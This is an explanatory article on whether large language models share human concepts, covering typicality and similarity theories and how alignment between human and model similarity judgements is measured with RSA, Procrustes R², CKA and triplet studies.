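# Do large language models share human concepts? How the match is measured and why it matters before decisions are delegated

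## What it means for a person and a model to share a concept

A concept is a mental grouping of things, such as "bird", "hammer" or "fair", that guides how a person names things, draws inferences and makes judgements. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and use the same words fluently. Psychologists and computer scientists test how closely the groupings behind the words match by asking people and models the same questions. They also compare the models' internal activity with human judgements and recordings of human brain activity.

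People and models both say that an apple is a fruit, but they may not share the concept, because they can disagree about what else counts as a fruit. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) tested the edges of such categories in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*. They took the items from a classic psychological study and asked people and AI systems whether the items belonged to their own categories and to mismatched ones ("Is an olive a vehicle?"). Models classed several items from the vegetable list as fruit, counted things from other lists as weapons, and grouped "words" with vehicles and clothing. The human participants drew the boundaries differently. Botany may explain some of the fruit answers, since a botanist also calls a cucumber a fruit, but nothing comparable explains grouping words with clothing. Even the botanist's category differs from the shopper's,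 though both are called "fruit".

Correct use of a word doesn't show that a model shares the human concept, for two reasons. First, easy questions test typical members of a category, on which many different groupings agree, and the model has probably seen the answer to "Is a car a vehicle?" in its training text. The second, deeper reason is that the same uses of a word can fit several meanings. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument, from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, to AI. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "a stage in the life of a rabbit", and everything the linguist sees fits all three. In a cruder example, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier badly to see whether people would notice, and it learned to apply the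 label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Its labels are correct as long as every wolf stands in snow.

### Concepts, typicality and borderline cases

An older theory held that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that every member meets and no non-member does. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people instead sort things by prototypes, sets of properties that members typically have. Birds typically fly, and a penguin doesn't, but it has enough of the other properties to count as an atypical bird. Rosch's typicality effects, in which people are slower and less accurate at categorising atypical members, proved robust. Rival theories hold that people store a few remembered examples, or that they rely on small causal theories, as when children insist that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look and act like a cat. According to the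 entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now accept that people use all of these kinds of information, and different ones on different occasions.

That entry also distinguishes two things often called a "concept": the mental representation that refers to something in the world, and the information a person uses to recognise and reason about that thing, which some philosophers call a "conception". Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is badly wrong about arthritis but is still thinking about it. By that standard, a model could hold strange information about fruit and still share our concept of it. Comparisons between people and models mostly concern the information, so a mismatch they find is a mismatch of conceptions, although the research literature calls it a mismatch of concepts. For practical purposes the information matters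 most, because it determines which cases a person or a model applies a word to.

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, yet both are fully birds. Some theorists concluded from this that judgements of typicality and membership must rest on separate mental processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, argued that both can depend on a single quantity, an item's similarity to the category's prototype (*sim*). Typicality is one function of it, T = t(*sim*), and degree of membership is another, M = m(*sim*). Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays near 0 for clear outsiders, rises through a borderline region and then levels off at 1. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to the prototype to be full members, but robins are more similar and therefore more typical. Hampton tested the idea on older data covering 482 items in 17 categories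 and found that a smooth S-shaped function of an item's typicality rating closely predicted the share of people who judged it a member. The model sets aside known cases in which typicality does not track categorisation, so it is best read as a good first approximation.

Everyone calls a car a vehicle, but people disagree about borderline cases such as an elevator. The same person may even answer differently on another day, as the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports. Borderline judgements also don't follow the rules of sets or probability. *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* (2007) discusses an earlier experiment in which 40 students judged how far an olive belongs to various categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, its membership was 0.5 for "fruits", 0.1 for "vegetables" and 0.8 for "fruits or vegetables". If these were ordinary probabilities,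 the last figure could not exceed the sum of the other two, 0.6. So a model that disagrees with one person about an elevator or an olive does not necessarily have a different concept. A comparison between the model and people needs to include how much people vary among themselves.

### Similarity as distance, and an objection

Most comparisons rest on the idea, associated with the psychologist Roger Shepard, that concepts are points in a mental space and seem less similar the further apart they lie. Under Shepard's 1987 law of generalisation, similarity falls exponentially with distance, s(a, b) = e^(−c·d(a, b)), where d is the distance and c sets how steeply similarity falls. This idea suits comparisons with language models well because they also encode words as points.

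Distances obey rules, though, and human judgements of similarity break them. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. In 1977 Amos Tversky reported that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality: if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a cannot be very far from c. Jamaica resembles Cuba (both are Caribbean islands) and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union (both were communist), yet Jamaica and the Soviet Union hardly resembled each other at all. Tversky proposed to compare lists of features instead:

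s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features of the two things, f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it. If people give more weight to the distinctive features of the thing named first in the question (α larger than β), the asymmetry follows, because most of the people asked could list many more distinctive features of China than of North Korea.

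People also rate the similarity of the same pair differently when other items appear beside it. Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common until the house is burning, when they become "things to save in a fire". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this as an example of what psychologists call an ad hoc category. Psychologists still use geometric models of similarity, and some theorists have modified them to address such problems. *A quantum geometric model of similarity* treats similarity as a quantum probability, so that asymmetries arise from the order in which a person considers the two items. But most comparisons of people with models use plain distances, which can't record that people find a comparison easier in one direction than in the other. A close match on these distances therefore leaves part of human similarity untested.

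### How a language model encodes a word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in its vocabulary has a static embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs, so the animal bat and the baseball bat start out identical. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens around it. After a few layers, the bat in a cave and the bat in a dugout have different, context-dependent embeddings. All these numbers result from training the model to predict text, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. Linguists had long suspected that the contexts in which a word appears reveal much of its meaning, an idea they call the distributional hypothesis.

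"The model's concept of a bat" could refer to any of dozens of lists of numbers, and which list is chosen affects the result. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on classic human data, including Rosch's. The layers that best separated birds from furniture and other categories were worse than the static embeddings at reflecting which birds people consider typical. The test covered only models whose internal numbers can be inspected, which excluded closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude.

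Models also differ in type. Encoder models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, build embeddings of a passage using the words on both sides of each token. Decoder models, the type behind today's chatbots, use only the preceding words to produce the next token. A decoder trained only on raw text is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to answer. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models by asking which of two objects was more similar to a third. The base models needed the word "Answer:" added to the question. The instruction-tuned models matched people more closely. Tuning may have changed their concepts, or it may only have made them better at taking the test.

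Multimodal models learn from images or other media as well as text. Rane and colleagues expect this to do a good deal to help models share human concepts, reasoning that people draw on the sight, feel and taste of apples to give the word "apple" its meaning. But Studdiford and colleagues found that multimodal training had little influence on their measure. Evidence from people is also mixed. Sensory and motor information affects how conceptual thinking unfolds, but some patients who have lost the relevant motor abilities can still name a hammer in a picture and say what it is for. These cases are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim about the body's role, that a concept is simply a re-enactment of bodily experience.

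### Answers, relations and processes

"Does the model share our concept?" can mean at least three things, and people can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Sharing a concept can mean that the model and people give the same answers. For example, the model calls the same things fruit that people do. This meaning is the easiest to test, but it is also the easiest for a model to satisfy by recall.

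Sharing a concept can mean that a person and a model relate it to other concepts in the same way. For example, people judge a cat more similar to a dog than to an elephant (University of Richmond Magazine, *AI's Vision Problem*), and one can ask whether a model does too. A model that answers correctly may still relate concepts differently. Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that a vision system that names hundreds of makes and models of car might still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. Agreement can also depend on the level of detail. Shani and colleagues found that every model they tested grouped items into roughly the same categories as people, at well above chance, but most only weakly tracked how typical each item was of its category. People and models can also differ in what they associate with a concept. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), GPT-5.4,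 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described abstract concepts with many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings and inner states. The models resembled one another more than any of them resembled people.

Sharing a concept can also mean that a model reaches its judgement much as a person does. Both right and wrong answers can mislead us about that process. Earlier studies found that the probabilities models assign to sentences are a poor guide to whether a described event is merely unlikely or impossible. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the models' internal activity instead and found patterns that separate such categories more reliably and help predict finer differences in human judgement. The models had encoded a distinction that their output probabilities obscured. But finding such a pattern doesn't prove that the model uses it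 as a person would, and Rane and colleagues make the same point about similar geometry in general. Agreement at this level is the hardest to establish because psychologists still disagree about the human process. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that researchers have faced this problem before with animals and infants.

### From concepts to decisions

These distinctions separate three kinds of alignment. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems organise the same concepts in the same way, and researchers can calculate it from similarity data. Concept alignment is agreement on the concepts used to describe a situation. Value alignment is agreement between an AI system's goals and what people want or hold to be right. People can share a concept and still have different goals, as when a landlord and a tenant agree on what rent is but want different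 rents. They can also share a goal without sharing the concept it depends on. A young child who sees the same amount of juice poured into a tall glass and a squat one believes the tall glass has more. The child and an adult may both want a fair split and still quarrel over it, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

Rane and colleagues conclude from cases like this that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align their values. In practice, this means someone should check a model's concepts before it makes or informs decisions for people. Scientific American observes that people ask chatbots every day for medical advice, legal guidance and verdicts on what is true. If a model sorts urgent cases from routine ones, its usefulness depends on which cases it counts as urgent. How much agreement to require is less clear. Rane and colleagues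 suggest at least as much as people have with one another, but researchers have yet to establish how much that is. The evidence on how well models' concepts match people's comes from similarity questions and word ratings given to both, from models' internal activity, from brain recordings, and from experiments in which researchers shift a model's concepts towards people's or let a model judge on their behalf.

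## How the match between two sets of concepts is calculated

A figure such as "a correlation of 0.83 between the model and people" results from a series of decisions, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) divides into five parts. Researchers choose the data (the concepts and how to present them), the two systems to compare, and the measurements to take from each, such as ratings, choices or internal activity. They then infer an embedding for each system from its measurements and use an alignment function to turn the two embeddings into one score. Changing any of the five parts can change the score.

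### Collecting the data

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how similar two things are, say from 1 to 7. Rating every pair of 20 concepts takes 190 questions. Many studies use THINGS, which has photographs of 1,854 everyday objects, and rating every pair of those would take 1.7 million questions. People also use scales differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 3.

Triplet tasks replace the rating scale with a choice. A participant sees a robin, a penguin and a hammer and picks the odd one out. Picking the hammer implies that the robin and the penguin are the most similar pair. Studdiford and colleagues used human answers from this version, but their models chose which of two items was closer to a third. They checked that the two versions produce comparable structures. The third item can also change which pair seems most similar. A bat goes with a robin when the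 third item is a hammer, but it may go with a mouse when the third item is a robin.

Researchers can also ask people to list the features of each concept ("has wings", "is made of metal") and count how many features two concepts share. People list what they think is worth mentioning, so the lists usually omit obvious facts, such as that a robin is smaller than a house.

Researchers can also skip the questions and read a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a word. They usually measure the similarity between two such lists of numbers by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Studdiford and colleagues decided against this because nobody has a general method for finding the part of a model that carries its knowledge of meaning, and because giving people and models the same test seemed fairer.

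The similarities derived from a model's choices can differ from those derived from its activations. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared both kinds in two open models, using 48 objects. The correlation between them was only 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a text model, and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. Qwen2-VL's choices matched human similarities fairly well (0.70) and its activations much less so (0.42), while Llama's choices and activations matched them about equally (0.51 and 0.49). A claim that a model "has human-like concepts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind was used.

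### From triplet choices to dimensions

Similarities have to be estimated from odd-one-out answers, which can never cover every triplet. The 1,854 THINGS objects form about 1.06 billion triplets. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million human answers from more than 12,000 people, equal to about 0.44% of the number of triplets. Each triplet contains three pairs, so an average pair still appears about eight times. Answers about one pair also help to estimate the similarity of other pairs if all the choices depend on a modest number of properties. Studdiford and colleagues used a mathematical bound to decide how many answers they needed. The bound is roughly n·d·log₂(n) for n concepts and d dimensions, or about 26,900 answers for 128 concepts in 30 dimensions. They collected 35,000 from each model.

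The method that Hebart and colleagues applied to the human answers is the sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. It gives each object i a list of weights, x_i, and assumes that people compare the three pairs in a triplet and keep the most similar pair together. The chance that i and j stay together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

p(i, j together) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

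Here x_i·x_j is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two objects' weights on each dimension and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "flies". A robin and a bat each have the weights (2, 1), a penguin has (2, 0) and a hammer has (0, 0). Given the robin, penguin and hammer, the dot product is 4 for the two birds and 0 for the other two pairs, so the formula predicts that people will keep the birds together 96% of the time. If the bat replaces the hammer, the prediction for the birds falls to 21%. The robin and the bat now have the largest dot product, 5, and are predicted to be kept together 58% of the time.

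A computer starts from random weights and adjusts them until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. Two restrictions make the result easier to interpret. No weight may be negative, so a weight can stand for how much of some property an object has. A penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each object scores on only a few dimensions. Researchers can then look at the objects with the highest weights on a dimension and name the dimension after what they share, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

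Researchers name the dimensions themselves. Du and colleagues fitted SPoSE to the choices of people and of two models, kept 66 dimensions for each, and noted that a single dimension usually mixes several attributes. Because the starting weights are random, they ran the procedure 20 times to see which dimensions reappeared. Most did so reliably, but one of Gemini Pro Vision's dimensions had a reproducibility of only 0.22. SPoSE also gives the same similarity in both directions (x_i·x_j = x_j·x_i), so it can't express the asymmetry that Tversky found between China and North Korea.

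### Comparing two similarity matrices

Once each system has an embedding, or simply a set of ratings, researchers can fill in a similarity matrix for each. *Representational geometry* describes what has since become the standard way to compare them, representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the dissimilarity of every pair of concepts in each system, then correlates the two lists. Because it uses only distances within each system, researchers don't have to match the parts of one system to the parts of the other. Comparing the systems point by point would require such a match. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed something like this for people in the 1990s, treating a thought as a position in the space of possible brain activity and comparing two people's positions. But no neuron in one head corresponds to a particular neuron in another, let alone to a unit in a language model.

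An invented example with four concepts shows the arithmetic. Dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, and rank 1 marks the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Model | Rank (people) | Rank (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| robin–bat | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| penguin–bat | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 |
| bat–hammer | 0.85 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 |
| robin–hammer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
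| penguin–hammer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83, which would look like strong agreement in a journal article. But for the three pairs of animals, ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The model places the bat closer to each bird than the birds are to each other, which is a serious mistake about birds. The score for all six pairs is still high because both sides place the hammer far from the animals and give the three pairs that include it the same ranks.

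A cruder system that distinguished only between animals and tools would do even better. If it gave every pair of animals a 0 and every pair with the hammer a 1, its rank correlation with people would be 0.88. Using triplets doesn't solve the problem either, because three of the four possible triplets contain the hammer, and the model's choices match people's on all three.

Real concept sets behave in much the same way. Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, took feature lists for 100 items, half of them animate, and broke the resulting similarity matrix into independent components. The first component, which mainly separates animate from inanimate things, accounted for 81% of the variation. The next two, which separate kinds of animal and kinds of object, accounted for about 4% each. They then simulated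 neural signals that carried different parts of this structure and ran RSA on them. A signal that carried only the animate-inanimate distinction correlated with the full matrix as well as, or better than, a signal that carried all three components. Signals that carried only the second or third component scored weakly, and their scores fell to zero when noise was added. RSA can therefore give a high score to a system that makes no fine distinctions and a low score to one that does.

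Breaking the score up is more informative than reporting a single number. Cox and colleagues recommend predicting where new items fall on each component separately, and checking the predictions among animals alone and among objects alone. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) does something similar for an image classifier. The overall correlation between the classifier's similarity matrix and people's was 0.55. The match on individual dimensions reached 0.80 for a few and declined gradually across the rest.

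### Procrustes R² and centred kernel alignment

Unlike RSA, which keeps only the distances between points, Procrustes analysis keeps the points themselves and turns and resizes one set to fit the other as closely as possible. Turning is harmless because the directions in an embedding are arbitrary. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that training the same algorithm twice on the same data gives two different vectors for "cat" because each run starts from random numbers, but the relations between "cat" and the other words stay the same.

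Let X be the human embedding and Y the model's, each with one row per concept and the same number of columns. The procedure looks for the rotation Q, the scaling s and the shift t that bring sYQ + t as close as possible to X. Then

R² = 1 − SSE_residual / SSE_human

SSE_residual is the sum of the squared distances that remain between each human point and its partner. SSE_human is the sum of the squared distances of the human points from their own centre. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means the fit is no better than putting every concept at the centre. Studdiford and colleagues used R² as their main measure.

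Even unrelated points get an R² above zero, because the procedure picks the best of all rotations. With 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, points scattered at random reach an R² of roughly 0.16. Also, if the gap between animals and tools makes up most of the spread in X, reproducing that gap accounts for most of the R², as it did for the RSA score.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is popular for comparing neural networks with one another. It resembles RSA but works on dot products, after subtracting each column's average:

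CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The two embeddings may have different numbers of columns, so a model that uses 768 numbers per word can be compared with one that uses 4,096.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that random, unrelated data can drive the common version of CKA to its maximum. This happens when each item has far more numbers attached to it than there are items. Every item then resembles itself much more than it resembles anything else, so both matrices have strong diagonals that match. A corrected version removes this effect, but researchers often write only "CKA" without specifying which version they used. Muttenthaler and colleagues list three ways to estimate the quantity behind CKA and warn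 that the choice can change the score a great deal.

In Studdiford and colleagues' data, RSA, CKA and Procrustes R² largely agreed about which models were closer to people, but such measures can disagree. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems. One devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and the other does the reverse. A regression can weight each neuron freely, so it scores the two systems as identical, which is right in that they contain the same information. RSA scores them as very different, which is also right, because A dominates the distances in one and B in the other.

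### How high a score could go

People disagree about triplets, so no model could match them all. The noise ceiling estimates the best possible score. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculated one from an experiment in which 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. They set aside one person's answer, took the majority answer of the other 29, and checked whether the two matched. Across every person and every triplet, the answers matched 67.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model that agreed with 60% of individual human choices would be doing well, because it would have covered 77% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling for similarity matrices, researchers usually correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's.

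A ceiling treats all disagreement as noise, although some of it comes from people who really do sort the world differently. It also belongs to a particular system. Du and colleagues tested how well each SPoSE embedding predicted choices that it had not seen during fitting:

| System | Own choices predicted | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% |
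| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% |

The last column slightly overstates the match, because guessing alone would reach about half of GPT-3.5's ceiling. If guessing is counted as zero, GPT-3.5's 87% becomes about 74%. Gemini's higher ceiling means that its repeated answers were more consistent than answers from different people. Engineers can raise this ceiling by setting a model to always give its most likely answer, which would make it almost perfectly consistent.

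These percentages measure how orderly a set of choices is, not whether a model agrees with people. The GPT-3.5 embedding, for example, was built from GPT-3.5's choices and tested on more of them. If a model always paired objects by colour, SPoSE would find a "red" dimension and a "yellow" one and predict the model's choices almost perfectly. Yet the model would pair a strawberry with a fire engine, where most people would pair it with a banana. To measure agreement, researchers have to test the model's choices against human choices or compare its similarity matrix with a human one.

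### Why a high score can mislead

Even a high match with people, if it is still well below any ceiling, does not show what produced it. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and round, and dogs are neither. On a set of objects like these, a system that registers only shininess and one that registers only shape will produce similar matrices. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, and they built networks to show how strong it can be.

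Researchers trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained a second on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that indicated the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel, classifying images almost perfectly with it and near chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the first network treated as similar. On images with the pixel, the representational similarity analysis (RSA) score between the two networks came close to the score between two normally trained ones. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances between categories, the score was much lower.

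Real photographs are unlikely to contain such a carefully placed pixel, but a further test showed that careful placement wasn't necessary. The researchers simply put the pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, with faces and bodies grouped within that. This was enough to equal a normal network's match with human brain recordings. Many other properties could have the same effect as the pixel, since cats resemble dogs more than ships in shape, colour and texture. The names of cats and dogs also appear in similar sentences. But Dujmović and colleagues added their confounds deliberately, and they acknowledge that their results can't show whether confounds explain the matches in earlier studies.

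Some philosophers would reject the complaint. Holists hold that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same pattern of distances represent the world alike by definition, even if one relies on shape and the other on shininess. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern depends on the test items. In their simplest demonstration, two fixed formulas give nearly the same distances as each other for a set of birds and bicycles, but quite different distances for a set of dogs and aeroplanes. This is a good answer to the way people use RSA in practice, because every study samples only a few concepts. It doesn't answer holism itself, which concerns the relations among all of a system's concepts.

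The opposite error is also possible, because codes that do the same job can have different similarity matrices (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*). Take four artificial neurons whose preferred compass directions are 90 degrees apart, each responding to any direction within 90 degrees of its preferred one. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ loses no information, because a simple readout can still recover every direction exactly. Yet the similarity between the responses to north and east is sin φ·cos φ, which varies from 0 to 0.5 with the angle. RSA would show a difference between the codes even though they work equally well for any task in which all directions count equally. Word concepts such as "bird" and "hammer" have no obvious equivalent of this rotation, so the result bears less directly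 on them, but it does mean that a low score is weak evidence that two systems work differently.

Adjusting a model before scoring it creates another problem. A model's internal numbers may contain the right information with the wrong emphasis, so researchers often learn a reweighting of them that best predicts human choices. This raises accuracy but makes it harder to tell which model was more human-like to begin with. Avitan and Golan tested this with 20 vision models. They fitted each one to millions of human triplet choices, used one of them to generate artificial choices with a human level of inconsistency, and then compared how well all 20 predicted those choices. The model that generated the data should have predicted it best every time, but it did so in fewer than 80% of the tests, even with millions of triplets. That is far above the 5% expected by chance, but it means that the best-fitting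 model in a real experiment may not be the right one.

### Controls

Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a similar mechanism from similar distances, but say they are not criticizing RSA itself. Most of the proposed remedies narrow the gap between the evidence and that conclusion.

Holding back some triplets for testing guards against a fit that has merely memorised its data, but not against a confound that runs through the whole set. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore advise testing on whole categories that were not used in the fit. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* offers a complementary method that treats both the people and the test items as samples, so that the margin of error covers people and items outside the study.

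Choosing items for which competing explanations predict different answers helps more. If animals and tools differ in every respect, a researcher can use penguins, bats and dolphins, for which shape, habitat and biological family suggest different groupings. Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe "controversial stimuli", items selected because two models make opposite predictions about them, so people's answers will contradict at least one of the models.

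A researcher can also build a matrix from an explicit hypothesis and compare its score with the model's. In the worked example, a simple split between animals and tools scored 0.88 and the model scored 0.83, so the model's score is not evidence that it understands birds. This check has limits. Cox and colleagues' simulation showed that a coarse code can fit a detailed matrix as well as a detailed code does, so it is safer to measure the match within categories.

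Using several measures guards against the quirks of any one of them. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) gathers 50 measures covering up to 241 models and points out that combining measures into a benchmark requires a rule, such as taking the average. But an average would hide the kind of disagreement shown in Muttenthaler and colleagues' two-signal example, so it is better to report the measures separately.

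Even with all of these precautions, most of the measures give large distances more weight than small ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a system may rely heavily on a distinction that takes up very little of its representational space. For example, an edible mushroom and a poisonous one may look alike, grow in the same woods and appear in the same sentences. A model that confused them would score almost as well on any of these measures as one that told them apart.

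## Giving people and models the same similarity questions

The most direct way to compare people and models is to give both the same experiment. A person and a model can each say which of three things is the odd one out, and researchers can then analyse the two sets of answers in the same way. This works even though nobody can read the concept "hammer" from a participant's brain cells, and outsiders can't inspect the numbers inside a closed model such as GPT-5.4.

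### 4.7 million choices from two early models

Du and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a text model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images, on the 4.7 million triplets of THINGS objects that people had already judged. Both models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. The study is still useful because it compares the properties behind the choices one by one, which isn't possible with a single score.

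People and Gemini saw photographs of the objects. GPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so it received each object's name and a short definition from a source such as WordNet or Wikipedia. The researchers looked for pairs of dimensions, one from the human SPoSE embedding and one from a model's, that gave the 1,854 objects similar weights. Each embedding had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart with a correlation above 0.4. That is a fairly loose standard, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation.

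All three embeddings had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. The models tended to divide these areas more finely than people did. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, for fruit and vegetables, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. But it lacked dimensions for how things look. The human embedding had dimensions for white, red and black, and for tubular, spherical and curved shapes. Gemini had some equivalents for shape, such as "round", but none for red or black. These gaps changed the models' choices. In one triplet, people went by the colour red, while GPT-3.5 went by whether the objects were protective.

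GPT-3.5 may have a concept of red even though its choices didn't reveal a dimension for it. A definition of "jacket" doesn't mention colour, but a participant looking at a photograph of a red jacket can easily see it. Du and colleagues report that a text model's choices come closer to people's when it receives a description of the particular photograph, so part of the gap came from giving people and the model different information. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because Gemini was given the photographs and still had no dimension for red. Gemini may have recognised the colour but given it little weight.

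People also drew on more properties at once than the models did. The researchers needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to reproduce 95% to 99% of an embedding's accuracy for people, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini. A model that groups a fire engine with a lorry because both are vehicles will often agree with people, but it will disagree when the third object is bright red and people find the shared colour more striking.

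Which model looks more human depends on the measure, since Gemini shared more dimensions with people but GPT-3.5's embedding was better at recovering ordinary categories. The researchers tested this with 1,112 objects in 18 categories, such as furniture, tools and weapons, by hiding each object's category and guessing it from the nearest category average. They were right 87.1% of the time with the human embedding, 83.4% with GPT-3.5's and 78.3% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance. So by 2024 even the weaker of these two models largely captured the broad categories, and most of the disagreement was about finer or more visual properties.

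Du and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and found that notable differences from people remained. Because of cost, they used only 2,171 triplets, too few to build an embedding for 1,854 objects, so the comparison couldn't show whether GPT-4 had gained the missing dimensions.

### Which kinds of model agree most with people

Comparing only two models can't show which of their many differences matters. Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects such as "lion", "banjo" and "car". The researchers then used Procrustes R² to compare each model's resulting embedding with the human one.

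They then fitted a regression that predicted R² from all the recorded model properties together, allowing for differences between model families such as Llama and Qwen. It accounted for 78% of the variation. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor. Tuned models had an R² about 0.13 higher than untuned ones with otherwise similar properties, and this estimate was 5.4 times its standard error. The estimates for the next strongest predictors were between 2 and 3 times their standard errors.

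One of these was embedding width, which is how many numbers the model uses to encode each token. On its own, width correlated with R² at 0.54, compared with 0.45 for the number of parameters and 0.41 for the number of layers. When the regression accounted for all the factors together, width still helped to predict R², but the number of parameters didn't. A natural reading is that a wider model has room for more distinctions between concepts, and that this matters more than overall size. The width of the layers' internal processing units also helped to predict R².

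This reading needs caution because the properties of models are correlated with one another. Models with more attention heads (the components that let one token draw on others) matched people better when heads were considered alone, with a correlation of 0.52, but in the joint regression more heads predicted a slightly worse match. A longer maximum text length also predicted a better match, even though the questions were only a line long, probably because long-context models are newer and better trained. Studdiford and colleagues say that establishing causes would require training new models while varying one property at a time. Their regression also gave models trained on images a somewhat lower R², but they had few such models, and other experiments test the effect of visual training more directly.

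For a handful of models, developers have published versions saved at successive stages of training, so the effect of tuning can be followed within a single model. The stages are training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training with rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The figures are Procrustes R²:

| Model | Base model | After example answers | After better/worse pairs | After checkable rewards |
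|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |

The trend is generally upward, but Llama fell after the first stage and OLMo 7B lost most of its gain at the last one.

These figures also help in judging whether tuning changes a model's concepts or only makes it better at taking the test. Random points already reach an R² of about 0.16 here, so the OLMo 7B base model, at 0.179, did hardly better than random answers would. Given the vast amount of text it was trained on, the model had probably learned that a lion is more like a bear than a banjo, but didn't treat the prompt as a question to answer. For the weakest base models, much of the gain from tuning could therefore come from following instructions better.

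Some evidence suggests that tuning also changes the concepts, or at least how the model arranges them. In the embeddings of tuned models, members of a category were closer together and the categories were further apart. But separating categories more cleanly can raise R² even if a model has learned nothing more about which animals resemble each other. Within categories, R² was higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food. Concrete words and typical members of a category also matched better, while words with several meanings matched worse.

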